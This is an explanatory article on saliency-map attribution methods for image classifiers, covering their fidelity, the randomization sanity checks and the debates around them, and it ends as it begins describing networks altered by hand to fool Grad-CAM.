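# Can Different Models Be Made to Show the Same Saliency Map? What Manipulated Heatmaps Reveal About Explanation Fidelity

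## What a saliency map computes and what makes it faithful

A saliency map, or heatmap, shows how much each part of an input mattered to a machine learning model's prediction. For a photograph, every pixel gets a score, shown as a colour at that pixel's position, often red if the pixel raised the model's output and blue if it lowered it. For a text, every word gets a score. The scores come from an attribution method, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* as a function that takes a model and an input with $d$ features and returns $d$ importance scores.

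Developers use heatmaps to check whether a model relies on the right evidence. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses on 250 search-engine images of each. It did well on other images from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test set. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and the classifier had learned the gender stereotype. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training images, and the retrained classifier reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set.

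A diagnosis of this kind is only as accurate as the map it relies on. Since 2017, researchers have built networks that work differently but produce the same map, and have changed maps while barely changing the predictions. They disagree about whether this makes the maps unfaithful, partly because "how much a pixel mattered" has several meanings and each attribution method computes a different one.

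### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier takes in the brightness values of an image's pixels and returns a score for each class, such as "cat" or "dog". In a neural network, layers of simple units compute the scores. Each unit forms a weighted sum of values from the layer before, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a nonlinear function. The most common one is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$, which passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. The final scores are the logits, written $S_c(x)$ for class $c$ and input $x$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

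$$P_c(x)=\frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

Attribution methods usually explain a class's logit rather than its probability. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred the logit for generating images typical of a class, because an optimiser can raise the probability of one class merely by lowering the scores of the others.

Suppose an image has just two pixels, with brightness $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a linear model computes

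$$S_{\text{cat}}=3x_1+x_2, \qquad S_{\text{dog}}=x_1+x_2.$$

For the image $(0.2,\ 0.9)$ the logits are 1.5 and 1.1, and softmax gives "cat" a probability of about 0.60. The input gradient gives the rate at which the output changes with each input value. For the cat logit it is $(3,\ 1)$, so brightening the first pixel by 0.01 adds 0.03 to the logit, and brightening the second by the same amount adds 0.01. In a linear model the gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every image, while in a deep network it varies from image to image.

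Even in this tiny model, the map depends on the choice of output. The second pixel raises both logits equally, so it shows up on a map of the logit but not on a map of the probability. The gradient of the cat probability is about $(0.48,\ 0)$.

### Seven attribution methods

The simplest map shows the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues approximated the network's score for class $c$ near an image $x_0$ by a linear function, $S_c(x)\approx w^{\top}x+b$, where $w$ is the gradient $\partial S_c/\partial x$ at $x_0$. At each pixel, they plotted the largest absolute value of $w$ across the three colour channels. The map shows which pixels would change the score most if they were altered slightly.

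A gradient measures the effect of small changes to the input, so it can miss a large effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input network, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, whose output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the function has saturated and the gradient is zero, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

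Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the pixel's own value:

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input estimates how much each pixel contributed to the score, compared with a pixel of value zero. In the two-pixel model the result is $(0.6,\ 0.9)$, so the second pixel now outranks the first. Both rankings are valid. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference with two investments, one of \$100,000 that grows by a factor of 1.05 over ten years and one of \$1,000 that grows tenfold. The gradient, $(1.05,\ 10)$, shows that the next dollar would grow more in the second investment, while the products, \$105,000 and \$10,000, show that most of the final capital came from the first.

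Multiplying the gradient by the input has side effects. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black has the value 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. A sharp edge in the photograph can also produce a sharp edge in the map even when the gradient has none.

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation. It starts from a baseline input $x'$, usually a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

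$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the saturating function, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The attribution is therefore $2\times 0.5=1$, the full rise in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients attributions always add up to $S_c(x)-S_c(x')$, the difference in score between the image and the baseline. They call this property completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough to approximate the integral to within 5%.

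SmoothGrad averages over random noise instead of along a line:

$$\hat M_c(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}M_c(x+g_k),\qquad g_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here $M_c$ is any gradient-based map and each $g_k$ is a fresh sample of noise. Smilkov and colleagues had noticed that the gradient at a single pixel changes sharply between images that a person cannot tell apart, even when the network classifies them all correctly. The average shows which pixels the score is sensitive to across images close to the original. They found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest maps, and that using more than 50 samples made little difference.

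Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it back through the network, layer by layer. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total to stay the same at every layer, so that the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the score. One common rule, the ε-rule, gives unit $i$ the relevance

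$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}\big)}\,R_j,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the value of unit $i$ times the weight of its connection to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Each unit thus hands its relevance down in proportion to what it received on the way up. LRP shows how the final score breaks down into shares for the pixels when every layer passes on its share this way. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints, which several rules can meet, and users mix them. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, used the ε-rule for the last layer and another rule for the convolutional layers.

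Guided Backpropagation changes the way the gradient itself travels. Backpropagation, the ordinary procedure, computes the gradient from the output backwards and stops the signal at any ReLU unit that was off. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, also stopped every negative signal:

$$R^{l}=\mathbf 1_{f^{l}>0}\;\mathbf 1_{R^{l+1}>0}\;R^{l+1}$$

In this formula, $f^l$ is the unit's activation, $R^{l+1}$ is the signal passed back from the layer above, and each $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The result is no longer a true gradient. According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), a pixel stands out only if it is connected to the output by a path on which every unit is active and every influence is positive. Guided Backpropagation therefore shows which pixels support features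 that increase the output, but it does not show evidence against the class.

Grad-CAM stops short of the pixels. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image and produces one grid of activations, or feature map, for each filter. Selvaraju and colleagues take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last such layer, average the gradient of the class score over the $Z$ positions of each map, and use the averages as weights:

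$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big)$$

The Grad-CAM map shows the regions where the last convolutional layer represents features that raise the class score. The map is coarse, with only 14 by 14 cells for the VGG network in the Grad-CAM paper, so software stretches it to the size of the image. Multiplying it by a Guided Backpropagation map restores the fine detail, and the result is called Guided Grad-CAM.

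In the two-pixel model, SmoothGrad gives the weights, $(3,\ 1)$, as the plain gradient does. LRP and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline both give $(0.6,\ 0.9)$, as gradient times input does. Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM are not defined for a linear model because they need ReLU units and convolutional layers, respectively.

### Fidelity and plausibility

Fidelity, or faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. Selvaraju and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between faithfulness and what they call interpretability. They expect a trade-off between the two because the only fully faithful explanation of a deep network may be a complete description of it, which nobody could understand.

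A saliency map can be faithful without looking good, and vice versa. Plain gradient maps look like scattered noise, but Smilkov and colleagues concede that the noise may be accurate, because the network may really depend on pixels that look random to a person. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) shows that an edge detector, an image filter that involves no trained model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. A better-looking map is not always more useful, either. When Selvaraju and colleagues asked 43 online workers which of two objects a map depicted, the workers were right 44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation and 53% with Deconvolution, an older method whose maps are less pleasing to look at. With Guided Grad-CAM, they were right 61% of the time.

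Researchers have often judged maps by plausibility because there are no known correct scores to compare them with. Smilkov and colleagues looked through 200 images to see whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. Ancona and colleagues object that people will prefer a method that matches their expectations over one that tracks the network more closely. Measuring how much of a map falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object has the same weakness. Sundararajan and colleagues examined an image of a cabbage butterfly for which the Integrated Gradients map also highlighted the leaf. The leaf lies outside any such box, but it may well have helped the network recognise the butterfly.

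Saliency maps have no known correct answer to be checked against, and the reason is mathematical. An image has thousands of pixels and a prediction is a single number, so infinitely many sets of pixel scores add up to it, as Wang and colleagues note. Each method selects one set by making assumptions, for instance about the baseline or about how relevance flows through a layer. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A claim that a map is faithful therefore needs to specify which property of the model it is faithful to. Researchers have tried to define this by proposing conditions that any faithful map should meet.

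### Two conditions on a faithful map

People expect models that decide differently to have different saliency maps. A developer who uses heatmaps to find a fault in a network needs the map to change when the fault goes away. Adebayo and colleagues illustrate this with a linear function $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, whose gradient map is $(w_1,\ w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the map.

No method can always meet this condition. In the two-pixel model, replace the term $3x_1$ in the cat logit with $7.5x_1^2$. At $x_1=0.2$ the slope is still 3, so the gradient map for this image is the same, but the two models differ for most other images. A map of one image is a short list of numbers, too few to determine a function defined for every possible image. A reasonable condition is that maps differ when the models use the given image differently, or that they differ somewhere across a large set of images.

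The other condition, which Sundararajan and colleagues named implementation invariance, is that models that compute the same function should get the same map. Two networks are functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal on every input, whatever their internal structure, and an invariant method gives them identical attributions. The argument for this condition is that attribution means dividing credit for the output among the inputs, so the network's internal parts should not affect the result. Training can also end at either of two sets of weights that compute the same function, and it would be odd for the explanation to depend on which.

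Their example is a pair of small networks:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$
$$g=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The inner expressions differ only when $x_1<1$, where both networks output zero, so $f$ and $g$ are the same function. At the input $(3,\ 1)$ both output 1. Integrated Gradients with baseline $(0,\ 0)$ gives $(1.5,\ -0.5)$ for both. LRP, with a rule that leaves the biases out of the denominator, gives $(1.5,\ -0.5)$ for $f$ and $(2,\ -1)$ for $g$.

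The cause is the chain rule, because computing a gradient step by step through a network's internal parts gives the same answer as differentiating the whole function directly. Any method built only from gradients of the output with respect to the input therefore does not depend on the network's internal structure. This covers the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The proportional shares in LRP do not obey the chain rule in general, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) accordingly lists LRP among the methods that fail the condition. However, the result depends on which LRP rule is used. If the denominators include the biases, LRP gives $(3,\ -1)$ for both networks. Ancona and colleagues prove that this version of the ε-rule equals gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinear units are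 ReLUs. In this example, though, the pixel scores add up to 2 while the output is 1, because the rest is assigned to the biases. Guided Backpropagation alters the gradient at each ReLU unit and Grad-CAM uses an internal layer, so the chain-rule argument applies to neither.

Functional equivalence requires much more than equal predictions on a test set. Real photographs fill only a small region, called the data manifold, of the space of all possible pixel arrangements. Two networks can agree everywhere on the manifold and differ off it. The gradient measures how the output responds when each pixel changes independently, and most such changes lead away from anything a camera would record. The two networks can therefore have quite different gradients on the same photographs where their outputs match. This does not violate implementation invariance, because the networks are different functions.

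### Measuring how alike two maps are

To say that two maps are the same, or that one has changed, researchers need a number. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pixel $i$, and no scores are tied among the $n$ pixels, then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. It can change greatly when signs are dropped. The maps $(3,\ 1,\ -2,\ 0)$ and $(-3,\ -1,\ 2,\ 0)$ have a correlation of −1, but their absolute values are identical and have a correlation of 1. Adebayo and colleagues report both versions for this reason. If a display shows only absolute values, readers cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

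The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from research on image quality and compares maps as pictures. For matching patches $a$ and $b$ of the two maps, with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that keep the fraction stable. Software averages the result over many patches, and identical maps score 1. SSIM rewards shared outlines and textures, so two maps that both trace the contour of a bird can score well even if they rank the pixels within it differently.

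Mean squared error is the average squared difference between two maps' scores, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(a_i-b_i)^2$. It is zero only for identical maps, and it depends on scale. The maps $(3,\ 1)$ and $(6,\ 2)$ rank the pixels the same way and look the same when each is drawn with its own colour scale, but their mean squared error is 5. Dividing each map by its total first reduces the error to 0.

These measures apply to the scores, but what a person sees also depends on how the scores are drawn. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few pixels often have much larger gradients than the rest, which can make a map almost entirely black unless the software caps the extreme values. They capped them at the 99th percentile. The same scores can therefore be drawn as pictures that leave different impressions.

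### Deletion tests

Comparing maps with each other does not establish that any of them is right. A deletion test compares a map with the behaviour of the network. The tester removes the pixels that the map ranks highest, runs the network again and records how far the output falls:

$$D(k)=S_c(x)-S_c(x\text{ without its top }k\text{ pixels})$$

The larger the fall, the better the map identifies pixels the network relies on. Removing a pixel means overwriting it with black, grey or random values.

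In the two-pixel model, blacking out the second pixel lowers the cat logit by 0.9, and blacking out the first lowers it by 0.6. The test therefore favours gradient times input, which ranked the second pixel higher. The result reverses if the tester records the probability instead, which stays at 0.60 without the second pixel but drops to 0.50 without the first. The result depends on the output measured, so anyone reporting a deletion test has to state which one they used.

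Which method does better can also depend on how many pixels are deleted. Ancona and colleagues ran the test on an image of a handwritten 0, setting pixels to zero one after another. They compared Integrated Gradients with occlusion, which scores each pixel by how much the output changes when only that pixel is removed. At first, deleting the pixels that occlusion ranked highest had the greater effect, but after about 20 deletions Integrated Gradients was ahead. They attribute this to occlusion measuring each pixel in isolation, while Integrated Gradients better captures the combined effect of many pixels.

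This reflects a limit on any list of scores. Ancona and colleagues require that, for every set of $n$ pixels, the scores add up to the change in output when the whole set is removed. They prove that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LRP and occlusion meet this condition for all $n$ only if the model behaves linearly. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a function that illustrates the difficulty, $\min(x_1,x_2)$. For the input $(1,\ 3)$ and the baseline $(0,\ 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each input's contribution over the orders in which the inputs could be added, gives each input half. Deleting either input takes the output from 1 to 0, so a deletion test gives each input full credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the first two answers somewhat subjective.

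Their main objection to deletion tests is that a photograph with scattered pixels overwritten is an off-manifold input, so the score may fall simply because the network never saw anything like it in training. Wang and colleagues also argue that a tester cannot easily separate the effect of losing important pixels from the damage done by the overwriting.

A common variant covers whole patches, and Selvaraju and colleagues used it to measure faithfulness. They masked patches of 2,510 images, recorded how the class score changed, and computed the rank correlation between those changes and each heatmap. Guided Grad-CAM reached 0.261, Grad-CAM 0.254 and Guided Backpropagation 0.168. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the existing methods. It was by this measure, but a correlation of about 0.25 is weak, and it is again unclear whether masking lowered the score for the right reason.

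## Trained and untrained networks that produce the same heatmap

Unlike a deletion test, which changes the image, Adebayo and colleagues' test kept the image and replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers. For some popular attribution methods, the heatmap stayed the same, even though nobody had designed the networks to produce matching maps. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that is unchanged cannot show what the trained network learned to use.

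### Randomizing the weights

One of the networks in the study was Inception v3, trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The correct class is among its five highest-scoring ones for 93.9% of test images. The researchers also trained a small convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron, which has no convolutional layers, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

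The cascading version of the test randomizes the output layer first and then works down towards the input, computing a new map at every stage. Inception v3 took 17 stages, one for each block of layers, and by the last one no trained weights remained. The layer-by-layer version randomizes a single layer and keeps the trained weights everywhere else, to test which layers a map depends on.

They measured similarity in four ways: rank correlation of signed values, rank correlation of absolute values, SSIM, and a comparison of histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges in each part of a picture. To calibrate these measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with pure noise. All four scores were within 0.002 of zero, so a high score indicates a real resemblance.

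The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights did. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change on any network, however many layers the researchers randomized, even though Guided Grad-CAM had performed best in both the user study and the masking test of the Grad-CAM paper. Guided Backpropagation maps also stayed the same on a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays.

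In the Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still recognisable after the researchers had randomized several blocks of the network. SSIM, HOG and the rank correlation of absolute values all reflected this resemblance to the original maps, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

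Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's own value, or by its difference from the baseline. Randomizing the weights scrambles the gradient, so each pixel's score is as likely to be positive as negative, and the signed correlation disappears. The pixel values don't change, so bright pixels still tend to get large scores of one sign or the other, and the photograph remains visible in the heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this without any network, by multiplying one image by two different sets of random numbers. The image dominated the result, especially when most of it was black.

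### Training on shuffled labels

A network with random weights is an extreme case, since nobody would use one. The data randomization test instead uses trained networks that have learned nothing useful. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained networks until they reproduced the shuffled labels for more than 95% of those images. The networks could only do this by memorising the label of each image, and they did no better than chance on new images.

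The researchers then compared maps from networks trained on true and on shuffled labels. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected patches. Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly this time, but for a handwritten 0 they still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The signs of the scores changed in the Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input maps, but the digit remained easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

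### How an untrained network can outline an object

The maps that reacted least to randomization were also the ones most like the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues trace the resemblance to the convolutional layers, using a network with a single filter whose ReLU outputs are added up to give the score. A simplified version has one row of six pixels, $(0,0,0,1,1,1)$, and the filter $(-1,0,1)$, which subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour. Only the two filter positions next to the step from 0 to 1 give a positive output. The score is therefore $(x_4-x_2)+(x_5-x_3)$ and its gradient is

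$$(0,\,-1,\,-1,\,1,\,1,\,0).$$

The map is zero in the flat areas and marks the edge, although the filter is untrained. The pattern of active ReLU units changes only where the image changes, so every pixel in a uniform region gets the same gradient.

Guided Backpropagation goes further and partly redraws the image. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, prove this for a network with one convolutional layer of $N$ filters and an output layer, all with random weights. Consider a small patch $y$ of the image. Each filter $w_i$ responds to the patch if $w_i\cdot y>0$, and a random weight $V_i$ connects this response to the class score. Guided Backpropagation adds up the filters that responded, but only those with a positive $V_i$. About half of all random filters respond to the patch, and all of these point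 at least partly in its direction. In every other direction they cancel out, so that for large $N$

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{ReLU}(V_i)\;\mathbf 1_{w_i\cdot y>0}\;w_i\;\approx\;\frac{c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert},$$

where $c$ is the standard deviation of the weights. The sum is a rescaled copy of the patch, and the patches together make up the image. The class has dropped out of the formula. The plain gradient also includes the filters with negative $V_i$, which cancel the positive ones, and only noise is left.

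This works because each filter covers only a small patch of the image. About a thousand colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels are enough to bring the error below 0.1. Nie and colleagues got a worse picture from 70,000 units in a fully connected layer, where each unit takes the whole image as input, than from 64 convolutional filters.

In a trained network the reconstruction is only partial, because the filters in the first layer have become edge detectors, which do not respond to blank patches, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers of the VGG-16 network and randomized the layers after them, the Guided Backpropagation map barely changed. When the whole network was random, the map showed every detail of the image, including the background. So the map depends on some of the trained weights, but hardly on the layers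 that turn features into a choice of class. Their other tests are consistent with this. They computed maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, and the two maps differed far less for Guided Backpropagation than for the plain gradient. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed.

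Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same weakness in several other methods, including a common form of LRP that passes back only positive contributions. It arises because each layer mixes the relevance again. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts at the first unit, the shares after one, two and three layers are $(0.6,\ 0.4)$, $(0.52,\ 0.48)$ and $(0.504,\ 0.496)$. If it starts at the second unit, the shares are reversed. The class determines where the relevance starts, but after a few layers the starting point makes almost no difference. Sixt and colleagues prove that long products of non-negative matrices generally converge in this way. On VGG-16, this form of LRP gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".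 Negative contributions prevent the convergence, so the form of LRP that equals gradient times input is not affected.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extend the proof about random networks to this LRP rule and two further methods. They interpret the result more favourably, as evidence that such a map shows the input information the network uses rather than how important each pixel is. On that reading, a Guided Backpropagation map can still help someone see what passes through a network's filters, but it does not explain why the network chose "cat" over "dog".

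### Signs and black pixels

Adebayo and colleagues had first published their findings in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). Sundararajan and Taly, two of the three inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in *A Note about* (2018) that their method seemed insensitive because of how the workshop paper compared the maps.

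Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients scores all of them zero, whatever the network. The workshop paper took absolute values, which put the black pixels at the bottom of both rankings and inflated the correlation. Two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of their entries are set to zero. Sundararajan and Taly repeated the comparison on 50 MNIST images. With the signs kept, the correlation between the trained and randomized networks' maps fell to 0.0. With absolute values but no black pixels, it levelled off at about 0.4. Chance alone would give a similar value, since multiplying an image by two different sets of random numbers gave a correlation of 0.424.

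As they randomized the weights, the network's output shrank towards zero and, because of completeness, so did the total of the scores. They pointed out that software usually hides this drop by stretching each map to the full range of brightness.

The reply settles the question for the numerical attributions. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which superseded the workshop paper, reports a signed correlation showing that Integrated Gradients does depend on the trained weights. But someone looking at the heatmap can still be misled. The junco remained visible in photographs without large black areas, and the SSIM and HOG scores still reflected the resemblance even though Adebayo and colleagues computed them on signed maps. Sundararajan and Taly acknowledge that people look at the pictures rather than the numbers, and that how attributions are displayed needs more work.

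### Images with only one object

Another objection is that the heatmaps may look alike because of the images chosen. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and the map for an untrained network may highlight it too. The resemblance would then not be evidence about the attribution method. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, may have the same problem.

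Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe this as confounding: the task determines both what the network learns and which images the researchers test it on. They propose to average the comparison over several tasks $t$ in which the image $x$ could appear:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big[S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big]\,\Pr(t\mid x)$$

Here $S$ is the map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is an untrained one. A method depends on the model if $\Lambda(x)$ is not zero.

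They then designed three tasks in which a correct map could not simply show the whole object. In the first, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the erasure. In the second, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. In the third, they put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to identify the picture that belonged to a fixed group of five classes, which it did with about 77% accuracy. In all three tasks, Guided Backpropagation maps of trained networks clearly differed from those of untrained ones. In the tasks with two objects, the trained networks' maps highlighted the relevant object.

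These experiments refute the broad claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. However, they offer only example maps, without similarity scores, and compare trained networks only with others that had not learned the task. They also do not test whether the map depends on the final layers. A network that has to name the espresso and disregard the baboon can learn convolutional filters that respond weakly to baboons, and according to Nie and colleagues, those filters would show up in the map. The map could still be insensitive to the choice of class. Yona and Greenfeld conclude instead that if both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation can pass, the test is too weak to help anyone choose between them.

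### Randomizing from the top down

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) begin *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* with a contradiction between two kinds of test. Using 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced each map's 30 highest-ranked patches with blurred copies and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. In the cascading test, Guided Backpropagation did worse than all three. Binder co-invented LRP, so he has a stake in the answer, but others can check the arguments.

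SSIM cannot distinguish a map that changes because the network changed from one that is merely noisy. It is low when the covariance between two maps is near zero, as it is for two maps of random noise. A method that output noise would therefore score almost perfectly on sensitivity to the weights. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may account for part of their good result.

Binder and colleagues also argue that the heatmaps of trained and randomized networks should look somewhat alike. Randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower layers' trained weights intact. If those lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake surface, no layer above them can, so a faithful heatmap should leave the patch blank both before and after randomization. Strongly active units also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of units is at least ten times as active as another of the same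 size, and random weights give the more active group a positive total contribution. By their theorem, the less active group then has at most about a 3% chance of contributing as much.

Some networks hardly change when one of their layers is randomized. ResNet-34, for example, has skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unaltered. After Binder and colleagues randomized one of its last convolutional layers, its 1,000 class scores still correlated strongly with the originals. A heatmap that changed completely would have misrepresented a network that was still computing much the same thing.

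This is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change, and not to expect a completely different map halfway through the cascade. It does not explain why Guided Backpropagation maps looked the same at the end of the cascade, when no trained layer was left, or why they are almost the same for different classes. The theory of image reconstruction explains both. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomization affects the explanation, and object only to using it to compare two methods that both pass.

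### The tests in recent work

The randomization test has become a routine part of evaluating attribution methods. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists it among the metrics of fidelity, in versions that randomize the whole network, single layers, or successive layers from either end. Other papers have changed the measurement. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, uses a faster variant that computes how much more complex the map becomes after full randomization:

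$$\Psi=\frac{\xi(\text{random})-\xi(\text{trained})}{\xi(\text{trained})}$$

where $\xi$ is the complexity of each network's map. This avoids SSIM, but two quite different maps of equal complexity would get a score of zero. *Playing the network backward* (2026) keeps the cascading test and deliberately leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues, in favour of rank correlation and HOG.

Whether two heatmaps count as similar can depend on the measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a classifier that produces its own heatmap with each prediction. After full randomization, the old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests almost no change, but the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, and the rank correlation was negative. Cosine similarity is nearly always high for smooth maps without negative scores. For example,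 the maps $(5,\ 4)$ and $(4,\ 5)$ rank their two pixels in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

The conflict Binder and colleagues found between randomization tests and other measures persists. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) compared attribution methods on VGG-16 using six measures of faithfulness, robustness and localization. Guided Backpropagation, computed at an early layer rather than at the pixels, beat Integrated Gradients on all six. Good results on such measures therefore cannot replace a randomization test.

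Researchers who explain weather models have added useful controls. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) compares the trained network's Integrated Gradients map with the maps of five randomized networks and with the input, to test directly whether the map is a copy of the input. It also compares the randomized networks' maps with each other and with the input, to show how much resemblance to expect without training. *GeoXplain* (2026) ran the test on Aurora, a large weather model. With random weights, the Integrated Gradients maps became almost constant, so the original maps did depend on what Aurora had learned. The paper presents this as a check on the software and adds that passing does not establish scientific validity.

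A faithful method must pass the test if the test is fair. If a method gives the same signed scores for a trained network and one that only guesses, across images where the two networks should differ, its maps cannot explain the predictions. But passing shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. A program that seeded a random number generator with the weights and drew the resulting noise would easily pass both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests. Grad-CAM also passed them, and researchers have since altered its heatmaps while leaving the network's predictions almost unchanged.

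## Networks rewritten by hand to keep their output and change their heatmap

Researchers can test whether a heatmap follows what a network computes by adding parts to the network that cancel out in the output but not in the attribution method. Unlike the randomization tests, this doesn't require scrambling the network's weights. It also requires no training, only algebra, which shows which step of the method goes wrong. One construction makes Grad-CAM fail through the internal layer it uses. Another changes the logits, which affects every method that explains a single logit.

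### A picture carried by an added filter

Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, started from VGG-16, whose last convolutional layer has 512 filters, each producing a feature map of 14 by 14 cells. They added a 513th filter with all its weights set to zero, then added a fixed picture of a smiley face, multiplied by a large constant, to its output. Because the filter does not respond to the photograph, the new feature map contains the same bright smiley for every input.

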